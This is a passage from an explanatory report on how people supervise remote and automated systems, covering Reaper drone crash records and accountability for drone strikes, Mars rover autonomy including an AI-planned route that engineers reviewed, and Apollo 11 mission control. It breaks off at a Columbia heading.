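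If the aircraft stops receiving commands for longer than a set time, its flight computer follows a stored plan. A Reaper that is flying too low first climbs in a preset direction, usually in line with the runway, and then follows a route that the crew loaded earlier. In the Predator B of 2006, the route was a loop. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), an aircraft that never regained its link could not land, and would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the way. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transportation accidents in the United States.)

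### The accident record

The Air Force Safety Center publishes counts of Class A mishaps, the military's most serious accident category. These are accidents that cause a death, a permanent total disability, the destruction of an aircraft or at least $2.5 million in costs (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*). The center's tables list 134 Class A mishaps for the Predator in 2.08 million flight hours, and 62 for the Reaper in 2.67 million hours through fiscal 2021.

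Air Force Times (2022) gives a mishap rate for crewed aircraft in fiscal 2021, and Air Force Times (2024) gives rates for crewed and uncrewed aircraft in fiscal 2023. Air Force Times (2018) reports that fiscal 2017 was the Reaper's best year up to then, with four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 flight hours.

| Aircraft | Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-1 Predator | All years in the tables | 6.45 |
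| MQ-9 Reaper | All years to fiscal 2021 | 2.32 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Fiscal 2017 | 1.4 |
| Crewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2021 | 0.94 |
| Crewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 1.18 |
| Uncrewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 2.91 |

In fiscal 2023, uncrewed aircraft had about two and a half times as many serious mishaps per flight hour as crewed ones. The early Predator had a much worse record. In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes. Air Force Times links the later improvement to operators' growing experience and increased flight hours.

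Rates per hour also make drones look safer than rates per flight would, because a long flight has only one takeoff and one landing. At the Reaper's long-run rate, a 14-hour flight has about a 1 in 3,100 chance of a Class A mishap. A two-hour flight in a crewed aircraft, at the fiscal 2021 rate, has about a 1 in 53,000 chance. But a crash that destroys a Reaper usually hurts no one, while the same crash in a fighter can kill the pilot. Commanders can reasonably accept a higher risk of losing an aircraft when no one is aboard, so the higher rate partly reflects how the Air Force chooses to build and use drones.

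More recent mishap counts don't show that drones have become more dangerous to operate, or safer. The Air Force had three uncrewed Class A mishaps in 2018, six in each of the next three years, then four, nine and seven, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), which describes this as an overall increase from the low point in 2018. The average is about six a year, and the counts vary around it no more than they would by chance if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

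Some of these losses had little to do with remote control. In December 2024 a Reaper's propeller came loose from its engine over the Mediterranean. The manufacturer suspected a retaining ring with a history of wear, but investigators could not confirm this because the wreckage was at the bottom of the sea. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes another Reaper that lost thrust over Africa in May 2023, about nine and a half hours into its flight. The crew then shut down the engine. A pilot on board would have faced the same engine failure, though they might have tried to glide to a runway.

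People caused or worsened other crashes. Investigators of the September 2023 loss blamed an inexperienced pilot's errors and an overbearing supervisor. Before an earlier crash in Nevada, contract technicians set up the ground station's throttle incorrectly. A pilot other than the one who flew the mission then skipped the part of the preflight checklist that would have revealed the mistake, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

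Enemy fire has recently destroyed about twice as many Reapers as accidents have. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet*, from April 2026, counts at least 16 lost over Iran and 7 that the Houthis shot down over Yemen in the spring of 2025. Air Force reports going back to 2021 describe 12 losses in accidents. The combat losses show how easily air defenses can hit a slow aircraft, but they are weak evidence of how well its crew controls it. They also show why the military values remote control, since no crew was aboard to need rescue.

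### The crash at Nogales

The most detailed public account of a drone accident concerns a Predator B that US Customs and Border Protection used to watch the Mexican border. It crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on April 25, 2006, and was the first uncrewed aircraft crash the NTSB investigated (Werfelman, 2007, *Reining in the UAs*).

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. Both had a "condition lever," whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the pilot's console, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever controlled the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle position, which locked the iris.

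Shortly after 3 a.m. the pilot's lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. The pilot decided to switch control to the camera console. The checklist required someone at each console and required the pilot to match the second set of levers to the first before switching. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot was in a hurry and did neither. When control switched, the lever position that had been locking the camera's iris shut off the engine's fuel.

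The pilot could see the aircraft losing altitude but did not know why. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, because camera operators don't use that data. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every kind of fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed. The pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too. The technician cut power to the ground antenna equipment to make the aircraft start its lost-link routine, which included a climb to 15,000 feet.

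That routine needed a running engine. Without one, the aircraft ran on batteries and, to save power, switched off its satellite link and the transponder that lets air traffic controllers track it. An automatic restart system could not work without the satellite link. The aircraft glided until hills and the curve of the Earth blocked the direct radio link, and it hit the ground within 100 yards of a house. No one was hurt.

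Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if the displays had made the fault easy to recognize. The aircraft's fallbacks were not independent of one another. Switching to the second console stopped the engine, and the lost-link routine, the satellite link and the automatic restart all depended, directly or indirectly, on power from the engine.

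The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the station. Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly only with an instructor present. The pilot had 519 hours on the original Predator, whose console has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. During the emergency, the pilot used a cell phone to call the instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. By the time the instructor arrived and saw that the levers were in the wrong place, they could no longer control the aircraft.

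The wider findings make it hard to blame the pilot alone. The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice before takeoff on the day of the accident. Staff had come to treat the lockups as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. Before the accident flight, a technician swapped the consoles' main processor boards, which may only have moved the fault from one console to the other. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft had also stopped when its crew switched consoles, but the crew restarted it.

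A checklist protects the aircraft only if a person under pressure remembers to use it. After the crash, engineers proposed a more reliable safeguard that would block a transfer of control while the two consoles' levers were in different positions. The da Vinci surgical robot already has interlocks of this kind.

The NTSB also criticized the lost-link routes. A contractor had chosen the waypoints using satellite pictures from a website, some of them one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor Customs and Border Protection used any other method to check that the routes avoided populated areas. Pilots did not know exactly where the aircraft would go first. The aircraft flew these routes without human control, but its behavior still depended on choices people had made earlier with little care.

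### Later crashes at the change of control

In two later crashes, control passed from the automation to a pilot whose throttle was in the wrong position, so blocking transfers between mismatched consoles would not have prevented them.

The crash in Japan happened at Kanoya Air Base on August 22, 2023. The pilot touched down normally and pulled the throttle back to idle. Three seconds later the radio link failed, and the aircraft automatically applied full power and took off again. The link came back six seconds after liftoff. Because the pilot had been landing by hand, control returned to the pilot's throttle, which was still at idle. The engine slowed and the aircraft stalled four seconds later. The pilot then pushed the throttle forward but raised the nose too steeply, which made the stall worse. The Reaper hit the runway 15 seconds after the link returned, and the loss was $21.5 million.

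The pilot could have prevented the crash by moving the throttle to match the automation's full power, or the crew could have prevented it by switching off the ground antenna so that the autopilot kept control. Once the link had failed, leaving it down was safer than restoring it with the throttle at idle.

The error occurred even though the pilot had more than 1,500 hours in the Reaper and was qualified as an instructor. Crews discussed lost links before every departure and arrival, and this crew had dealt with link problems daily during its deployment. The warnings were also clearer than at Nogales, with a loud beep, a red message and a change in the camera picture. The investigators blamed both the loss of the link and the crew's response, and found that a damaged antenna cable and degraded fiber-optic connections had contributed to the link problem.

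Six months later, a crew in Africa used automatic takeoff. The computer set the engine to full power, but the crew skipped the next checklist item, which was to move the pilot's throttle to match. As the aircraft climbed, the pilot turned off the automation and the engine dropped to the throttle's setting of zero. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*, the pilot pushed the throttle forward 22 seconds later, one second before impact. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributed the crash to the skipped step and the pilot's slow diagnosis, and put the loss at $25.8 million.

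In all three accidents, a lever's position became a command when control changed, although no one had chosen that position for the new situation. Shneiderman's chart, which would place the Reaper high on both automation and human control, does not show what happens when a person takes over from the machine. One possible remedy is for the engine to keep its current power until the pilot's throttle matches it. This would have helped in Japan and Africa, but it could cause trouble in an emergency where the pilot needs to change the power at once. Better automation alone would not have been enough, since the automatic systems worked as designed in both cases.

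### Keeping crews in the seats

A crew of two flies a Reaper, and a patrol that continues around the clock takes 168 crew-hours a week. If each crew flew 40 hours a week, the patrol would need more than four crews, even with no time set aside for briefings, training, leave or illness. The Air Force has considered ten crews, or twenty people, optimal for each continuous patrol, not counting launch crews, maintenance workers and the analysts who study the video.

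In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the Air Force had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its own targets and was not tracking its overall progress toward having enough of them. The Air Force had offered pilots retention bonuses of up to $35,000 a year. It had also adopted a policy of giving crews regular periods away from combat missions, similar to deployed troops' time at home, but had too few people to carry it out fully. Air Force researchers who surveyed crews in the early 2010s attributed burnout mainly to long hours, changing shifts and short staffing, and less to combat.

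Some of the pressure eased after the Air Force ended production of the MQ-9A Reaper in 2020 and the US withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 reduced demand for patrols. But some shortages remained. In the 2023 crash at Kanoya, the pilot was also serving as operations supervisor because the unit had too few people, although investigators found no evidence that this contributed to the crash. The war with Iran then put the remaining Reapers back in heavy use.

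An obvious way to reduce staffing is to give each crew more aircraft. Air Force Special Operations Command has tested one crew controlling three Reapers at once. This may work well while the aircraft are circling on autopilot. But after the Nogales crash, the NTSB warned that a single pilot who could manage a routine flight might be overwhelmed in an emergency, and recommended keeping a backup pilot or equivalent support readily available. A crew with three aircraft would need a similar reserve, because an emergency on one would otherwise leave the other two with little human supervision.

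### Who answers for a strike

The Air Force prefers "remotely piloted aircraft" to "drone" because the term makes clear that a person is flying. Mark Rosenker, then the NTSB's chairman, took the same view after the Nogales crash. "The pilot is still the pilot," he said, whether at a remote console or in a cockpit (quoted by Werfelman). Shneiderman agrees. This view largely works for crashes, because investigators can establish who should have moved which lever, even if they also blame the manufacturer or the agency. It is harder to apply to air strikes, because the pilot seldom decides alone what to attack.

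On February 21, 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for more than three hours. The commander of a US special forces team in the area believed that the vehicles carried Taliban fighters, but the passengers were civilians. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. The Predator crew disputed this, and the report that reached the ground commander described adolescents. The commander approved an attack by Army helicopters, which killed as many as 23 people.

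The Predator's pilot controlled the aircraft throughout but did not fire or give the final approval. The Army's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, criticized the Predator crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, and command posts for failing to give the ground commander a proper analysis of the evidence. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. The Air Force said it had disciplined the crew but did not say how. No one faced a court-martial.

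On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul's airport, US forces followed a white Toyota in the city for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. A missile from a Reaper drone killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The decision to fire belonged to the commander of a strike cell, a team that combined video from several drones with other intelligence.

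The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found confirmation bias, breakdowns in communication and mistakes in carrying out the operation, but no violation of the law. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said considered this easy to miss at the time. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, publicly took responsibility. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin later accepted senior commanders' recommendation against punishing anyone.

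The name "remotely piloted" therefore identifies who controls the aircraft but not who is responsible for a killing. At Uruzgan, different people saw the children, described them, approved the attack and fired. In Kabul, a general accepted responsibility in public, but no one lost rank or faced charges. Hours of observation by many people did not prevent either mistake, because they interpreted what they saw according to what they already believed. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the strike team's assumptions, so that the team's judgment would also have a fallback.

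Remote operation does have one advantage for accountability, though it depends on deliberate record-keeping. Investigators of both strikes could compare the decisions with hours of recorded video, and the transcript of the Predator crew's conversation at Uruzgan eventually became public. At Nogales, however, no one had recorded the conversations in the ground station or the pilot's telephone calls, and the NTSB asked Customs and Border Protection to record them in future.

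### When the enemy attacks the link

Predators and Reapers flew mostly over countries whose fighters had little ability to jam a satellite link. Both armies in the war in Ukraine jam radio signals along much of the front. Many of the drones there are small and cheap, and their pilots steer them toward a target by watching live video through goggles. Jamming can cut off the commands or the video in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is low and hills or buildings already weaken its signal.

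To resist jamming, some drones change radio frequencies. Some unwind a fiber-optic cable behind them, which radio jammers cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and may snag. Others carry software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the final few hundred meters without a link to the pilot. Satellite navigation can also be jammed, so some drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored maps.

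The number of drones adds to the pressure for automation. Ukraine builds millions of drones a year, and an army that needs a trained pilot for each one in the air will run short of pilots before drones. A drone that can hold its course, avoid obstacles and complete an approach needs less of a pilot's time, even when the link works.

US programs are moving in the same direction. In 2025 the Air Force began flying two prototypes of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany fighters. A pilot is supposed to assign them tasks and leave the detailed flying to software. The Pentagon also announced plans to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones, with the first orders in 2026. That is more drones than any force could staff the way it staffs a Reaper patrol.

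Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to control the weapon until it strikes. If jamming cuts the link to a drone, people can exercise that judgment only beforehand, by deciding what it may attack, where, for how long, and when it must abort.

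## Mars rovers and the communication delay

The operators of a Mars rover have to make their decisions in advance, because no command from Earth can arrive in time to steer the rover around a rock. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California has operated rovers this way since 1997. The newest, Perseverance, landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to study its rocks and collect samples.

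### Why no one can steer a rover from Earth

Earth and Mars are about 55 million kilometers apart at their closest and about 401 million at their farthest. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometers per second, so a command takes about 3 minutes to arrive at the closest distance and about 22 minutes at the farthest. The round-trip delay is between about 6 and 45 minutes. At the average distance of 225 million kilometers, the round trip takes 25 minutes, roughly a thousand times the delay that a Reaper crew works with.

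Perseverance covers about 93 meters an hour when it navigates by itself, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). At the average distance between Earth and Mars, a signal takes about 25 minutes to travel both ways, so the rover would move almost 40 meters between taking a picture of a hazard and receiving an order to stop. Its operators could instead move it a little and wait for a new picture, as people in laboratory experiments with delayed controls learned to do, but this would be much slower. Perseverance drove 411.7 meters on its best day, June 19, 2025. In one-meter steps with a 25-minute wait after each, that drive would take about a week of uninterrupted work.

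The link is also intermittent. Mars rotates, so Earth is below the rover's horizon for about half of each Martian day. The rover can send data directly to Earth only slowly, so it relays most of its pictures through spacecraft orbiting Mars, which pass overhead a few times a day for roughly ten minutes each. If the operators received pictures three times a day and allowed one meter of driving after each set, the 411-meter drive would take more than four months.

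### One day of operations

The team usually starts planning in the Martian afternoon, after the rover has finished most of its work and sent its results through an orbiter. Engineers check the rover's condition and whether the last plan succeeded. Scientists study the new pictures and agree on what to do next, such as which rock to measure or which way to drive. Their choices have to fit within the time, energy and data volume available.

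Specialists called rover planners then turn these aims into sequences of commands. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they plan a drive by studying the terrain and sketching a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. They can also mark zones that the rover must not enter. They test the commands in a simulation and correct them, and the team reviews the complete plan. NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas around the world, sends the plan to Mars in time for the rover's next working day. The rover carries it out and reports back, and the cycle begins again.

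A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a team that follows the rover's clock starts work about 40 minutes later each day. Rover teams have done this for the first months of a mission and then returned to ordinary working hours. During ordinary hours, the rover's results sometimes arrive too late for the planning shift, so the team has to either plan without knowing exactly where the rover is or choose activities that don't depend on its location.

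### What the rover does on its own

Between waypoints, Perseverance's navigation software, AutoNav, takes pictures as the rover drives, builds a three-dimensional map of the hazards and picks a path. A second program, visual odometry, measures how far the rover has moved by tracking features of the ground from one picture to the next. The difference between this distance and the distance the wheels have turned shows how much they are slipping.

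The planners choose how much freedom the software has on each stretch. Maimone and colleagues give the share of the total distance driven in each mode up to December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around hazards it detects and around keep-out zones | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops if it detects an obstacle | 0.6% |
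| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and does not act on its own hazard map | 23.4% |

NASA usually gives a higher figure. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that AutoNav evaluated the terrain during more than 90% of the driving. The difference is probably unguarded drives, on which the software mapped the ground but could not change the route. Three-quarters is therefore the better estimate of how much of the driving the rover steered itself.

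Software also chooses some of the rocks the instruments examine. A program called AEGIS, in routine use on the Curiosity rover since 2016 and later installed on Perseverance, finds rocks in camera images and ranks them by properties that scientists specify, such as size and brightness. It then points a laser instrument at the best match to analyze the rock's chemistry. Its developers reported in 2017 that on Curiosity it picked the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without it.

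Since October 5, 2023, Perseverance has also adjusted its own schedule. Ground planners can't predict exactly how long an activity will take or how cold the rover will be, so they used to overestimate and add a margin, which left time and energy unused, according to a presentation by JPL (2024). The newer software, On Board Planner, builds a schedule on Mars from the activities the team has requested. It reschedules when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected, according to JPL (2025). While building a schedule, it doesn't move activities it has already placed, which saves computing time.

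In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026), the scheduler's developers Chien, Francis and Gaines report a significant drop in idle time. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. However, the team no longer knows in advance exactly when each activity will happen. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes addressing this by running the same scheduling algorithm on Earth, so that planners can predict how the rover is likely to handle a plan and later reconstruct what it did.

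### When the rover stops

The rover halts an activity when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers have set, for instance on wheel slip, tilt or the force on its arm. It then waits for instructions. The mission loses a day or more, but stopping seldom endangers the rover, so the team can try things that may not work.

The planners distinguish between the risk of such a halt and the risk of damage. In July 2025, scientists wanted to grind the surface off a small rock that seemed likely to rotate under the drill. The engineers decided this could not harm the hardware. The rock did move, and the arm stopped when it lost pressure against the rock, but the drill had already gone deep enough to expose a usable patch. An attempt in March had failed when they accepted a rock that was more uneven than their guidelines allowed and the drill slipped early on.

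Limits can also be too strict. Perseverance landed with software that kept it from climbing slopes steeper than 16 degrees, based on how Curiosity's test vehicle performed in pure sand. Partly because of this limit and partly because of dense rocks, the rover could not use AutoNav at all for two months in the spring of 2024. During those months, people's caution years earlier restricted the rover's autonomy more than its ability to detect hazards did. Engineers later raised the limit after simulations showed this would not make driving worse overall.

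### Distance and autonomy compared with earlier rovers

On October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke the rover Opportunity's record for the greatest distance driven on another world. The averages below are each rover's total distance divided by the number of Martian days it operated, including days when it was parked.

| Rover | Total distance | Average per Martian day | Share driven autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
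| Spirit (2004–2010) | 7.7 km | 3.5 m | About 5% |
| Opportunity (2004–2018) | 45.16 km | 8.8 m | About 5% |
| Curiosity (2012 to October 2026) | 38.07 km | 7.6 m | About 6% |
| Perseverance (2021 to October 2026) | 45.22 km | 22.5 m | Over 90% |

The figure for Curiosity comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), and the other shares come from JPL. The table uses JPL's broader definition for Perseverance. Under the stricter definition, Perseverance's share is 75%, still more than ten times Curiosity's.

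Autonomy explains only part of the difference in distance. The mission's plan also calls for long drives between sampling sites, and Perseverance has a second processor dedicated to analyzing images. But driving autonomously no longer slows the rover down. Perseverance averaged 93 meters an hour when avoiding hazards by itself and 82 when following a path sent from Earth, though planners may have sent paths for harder ground.

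The next step is to let the rover find its own position on a map. Small errors in visual odometry add up over a long drive, and the resulting uncertainty limits how far planners can safely send the rover in one plan. In February 2026, Perseverance compared its pictures with an orbital map stored on board and corrected its position without help from Earth. It did this on a processor previously used for the radio link with the helicopter Ingenuity. The processor's memory had become unreliable, so engineers had the software avoid the known bad memory cells and repeat the calculation until two results agreed to within about 10 centimeters. On the first full run, one attempt failed and the next two matched.

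### Routes planned by an AI model

People still set Perseverance's waypoints until December 2025. On December 8 and 10, the rover drove 210 and 246 meters along routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The model worked on Earth and did not control the rover directly.

JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. It analyzed orbital images of the area and slope data, and identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, criticized and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the language that rover planners use.

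The engineers then ran the commands through the rover simulation that the team uses every day, which checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and changed it before sending it, though JPL's announcement says the AI created it "without the input of human route planners." Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the planners divided the route more finely there. The review was useful because the planners had evidence that the model lacked, and with only the same orbital pictures they might have approved the original route.

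Two successful drives are little evidence of reliability. If one AI-planned route in five were bad enough to fail, two in a row would still succeed 64% of the time. AutoNav was steering around obstacles between the waypoints, so it could have made up for a mediocre route. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time, but Anthropic, which reports this estimate, has an interest in the result.

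By October 2026, the method had not become the normal way to plan a drive. JPL still described rover planners on Earth as the people who select the waypoints. JPL says it wants such tools to support drives of a kilometer or more with less work for operators.

### Failures and recoveries

Spirit nearly failed in January 2004, less than three weeks after it landed. Its flash memory had accumulated more files than its software could manage. Each time the computer started, it tried to read this memory, ran into an error and restarted. It did this more than 60 times in a few days, which kept the rover running at night and drained its batteries. Engineers worked out the probable cause and ordered the computer to start without using the flash memory. They then deleted files, and the rover resumed operations in early February.

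The rover had automatically responded to the fault by restarting, which made things worse, and people had to work out how to recover it. They could do so because the rover could still receive commands and start without the faulty part. The pilot of the Predator B that crashed at Nogales had no such independent way to recover the aircraft.

In May 2009, Spirit's wheels broke through a crust into loose sand hidden beneath it. One of its six wheels had stopped working three years earlier. Engineers spent months rehearsing an escape with a test rover in a sandbox, but NASA gave up trying to free Spirit in January 2010. The rover could not tilt its solar panels toward the low winter sun, and it sent its last signal that March. The slow pace of operations gave the team plenty of time to think, but none of its plans freed the rover.

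Perseverance also had trouble with loose ground in the autumn of 2024, on a slope called Summerland Trail. The planners had expected an easy climb because the ground looked like terrain rovers had crossed before, but the wheels slipped so much that the rover repeatedly stopped itself. The planners raised the slip limit, tried driving backwards and across the slope, and eventually got the rover to firmer ground on the northern side, where rocks showed through the sand.

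A few weeks later, the rover reached a 75-meter stretch of ground so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track. Visual odometry failed 34 times there, 42% of all its failures on the mission up to December 2025, and two drives ended early. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 meters. They knew that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward, and the ground was firm. The rover got across. The planners had overridden a safety limit, but they had a day to think about it and used a calculated limit in its place.

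Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, navigated by tracking features on the ground with a camera. Its last flight, the 72nd, took it over smooth sand ripples on January 18, 2024. Investigators concluded that the navigation system had probably found too few features to follow, so the helicopter landed while moving sideways, and the impact broke its rotor blades. Ingenuity's longest flight lasted 169 seconds, and a signal from Mars takes 183 seconds to reach Earth even when the planets are closest, so every flight ended before anyone on Earth could know it had begun.

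A rover that has lost track of its position can stand still until the next day, but a helicopter in the air has to come down. Ingenuity was still a success by its original standard, since NASA had planned at most five flights.

### How the team thinks through the rover

The sociologist Janet Vertesi observed the Spirit and Opportunity teams at work. *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015) describes how team members learned to judge a scene by what the rover could see, reach and drive over. They moved their own arms and bodies to work out how the rover would have to position itself. They also processed the same picture in different ways, to highlight soil types for a geologist or hazards for a driver, and drew their plans on the processed images.

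Vertesi found that the team made its decisions by consensus. Before a plan went ahead, the person leading the meeting asked each group whether it was happy with the plan, so engineers who were worried about a wheel or scientists who wanted a particular rock could object. This also spread responsibility for each plan across the team.

William Clancey, a computer scientist who studied the same mission for NASA, objects in *Working on Mars* (2012) to calling a rover a "robotic geologist." He argues that the scientists were the explorers and the rover was a mobile laboratory that they programmed. They felt that they were on Mars doing fieldwork through the rover, rather than giving orders to a machine.

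Both books support Shneiderman's view that a rover is a tool and not a teammate, but NASA's public language often suggests the opposite. JPL's announcement of the distance record calls Perseverance a "six-wheeled geologist" and quotes Mark Maimone, a deputy leader of the rover's robotic operations team, crediting the record to the rover "making its own decisions about the path." Clancey's objection still holds for the science, since people decide what to investigate and interpret the results even when AEGIS picks the rock, but it is weaker for the driving. Spirit and Opportunity drove themselves only about 5% of the way, so the planners whom Vertesi and Clancey watched had worked out most of the movements in advance. A planner who sets waypoints for Perseverance has less reason to imagine each movement.

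### Teleoperation or delegation

Shneiderman describes the rovers as combining advanced automation with human teleoperation. That is correct in the broad sense of "teleoperation", but no one guides the rover while it moves. "Delegation with review" is more precise, because people set the goals and limits, check the plan before they send it, and study the results afterwards.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the rover's steering between waypoints is at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. Claude's route was at level 5, since the rover followed it only after the planners approved it. The planners had more power over Claude's choice of route than over the rover's steering, because they could inspect and change the route before the rover followed it. The delay forces the team to work this way and also gives them hours to do it.

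The rover is a good example of control exercised in advance, which the da Vinci surgical robot could not provide. Conditions on Mars suit this kind of control. The rover moves slowly, it can usually stop safely at any moment, and no one is nearby to be hurt. In January 2025, the mission suspended operations for twelve days because of wildfires near JPL, then resumed. A surgeon or a Reaper crew could not leave in the middle of a job.

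The arrangement also takes a lot of labor. The robotic operations team alone has had up to 60 engineers, hundreds of scientists work on the mission, and many people spend hours on each day's commands. By December 2025, Perseverance had driven for about 467 hours over 1,710 Martian days, an average of 16 minutes a day, though the team also runs the arm, the drill and the sampling equipment. The rovers are therefore a poor guide to Shneiderman's regional traffic centers and to any system whose reviewers have minutes instead of hours.

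Between September 2024 and December 2025, the robotic operations team lost 25 people, or 53% of its staff, to layoffs, budget cuts and other departures. The mission replaced only 40% of them, which implies that the team shrank from about 47 people to about 32. Perseverance still set its one-day driving record during this period, but less visible work suffered. After the fires, the remaining staff took extra planning shifts and fell behind on longer-term projects. When new driving software reached the rover in August 2025, the team had to leave some features switched off because it had not finished testing them. Testing was first delayed when engineers borrowed motors from the test rover for another experiment, but it was still incomplete when Maimone and colleagues wrote, and they partly blame short staffing.

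## Spaceflight mission control

Rover planners usually have hours to choose a command, but flight controllers supporting a crewed landing may have only seconds. NASA's mission control in Houston prepares for this by making as many decisions as it can before the flight and dividing the rest among specialists. The method helped Apollo 11 land on the Moon in 1969, but it failed the crew of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, even though engineers had suspected wing damage since the second day of the flight.

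### How the room works

A flight director runs the room and has the final say, so the crew doesn't get conflicting orders. Each controller watches one system, such as guidance, electrical power or the crew's health, because no one could follow every measurement at once. Each controller also has a back room of engineers who know the system in more detail and can study a fault while the controller keeps watching the rest of it. Normally only one person, the capsule communicator or "capcom," talks to the crew, so they don't hear half-finished or contradictory advice.

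Flight rules specify in advance how to respond to particular failures. Each specific rule in NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) lists a failure, the phase of flight when it happens and the action to take. The stated purpose is to minimize "real-time rationalization." People who badly want a mission to succeed can talk themselves into continuing, and a rule written weeks earlier makes that harder. The flight director could still depart from the plan after analyzing the situation.

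The rules also guarded against bad data and lost contact. Where possible, flight controllers were to request an abort only if two independent indications showed the same failure, a protection that the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software lacked. The spacecraft's commander could take any action that seemed essential to the crew's safety, and took charge of the mission if the radio link failed.

Before a step that is hard to reverse, the flight director polls the controllers, and each answers "go" or "no-go." The poll makes everyone check their own system and gives a worried specialist a chance to object without interrupting. In simulations, instructors feed false readings into the consoles to expose gaps in the rules and in the team's knowledge. Controllers also keep running logs and write notes for the next shift so that problems aren't forgotten when the shift changes.

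### The Apollo 11 program alarms

On July 5, 1969, eleven days before Apollo 11 launched, simulation supervisor Richard Koos gave the landing team a 1201 computer alarm during a simulated landing. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, couldn't work out what the alarm meant and called off the landing, which was a mistake because the lander could have continued. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, Koos reprimanded Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, and put the team through four more hours of training on such alarms the next day.

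Kranz told the controllers to prepare a response to every program alarm. There were about 40, and Bales recalled that about ten required judgment, according to an article reposted on a pilots' forum as *Apollo 11*. Jack Garman, a computer specialist in Bales's back room, helped write the responses. For the alarms that required judgment, the response was to continue if the alarm did not recur too often and nothing else seemed wrong.

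On July 20, a little over five minutes into the final descent, the real lander's computer raised alarm 1202. Bales and Garman saw from their notes that it was closely related to 1201. The capcom told the crew they were "go" less than half a minute after they reported it. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) lists four more alarms, the last three within 42 seconds. The notes gave no number for "too often," so Bales still had to judge whether the alarms were coming too often.

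The alarms meant that the computer had run out of temporary memory. Adler (1998), one of the lander's programmers, explains the two codes in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*. Every job the computer was running needed one of seven small blocks of memory, and larger jobs also needed one of five bigger blocks. Alarm 1202 meant that no small block was free, and alarm 1201 meant that no bigger block was free. The way the rendezvous radar's switches were set had given the computer unnecessary work. Each time it ran out of memory, it restarted, resumed steering the engine from about where it had left off, and dropped the unnecessary jobs. MIT had tested this restart feature extensively.

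The automation had therefore already handled the overload when the controllers heard about it. They contributed by knowing this and not ordering an abort, which would have given up the landing and required a dangerous maneuver close to the surface. Bales had called an abort over almost the same alarm in a rehearsal fifteen days earlier, and that experience probably kept the team from aborting the real landing. The team was also lucky that Koos had picked a fault for the rehearsal so similar to the one that occurred.

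### Columbia

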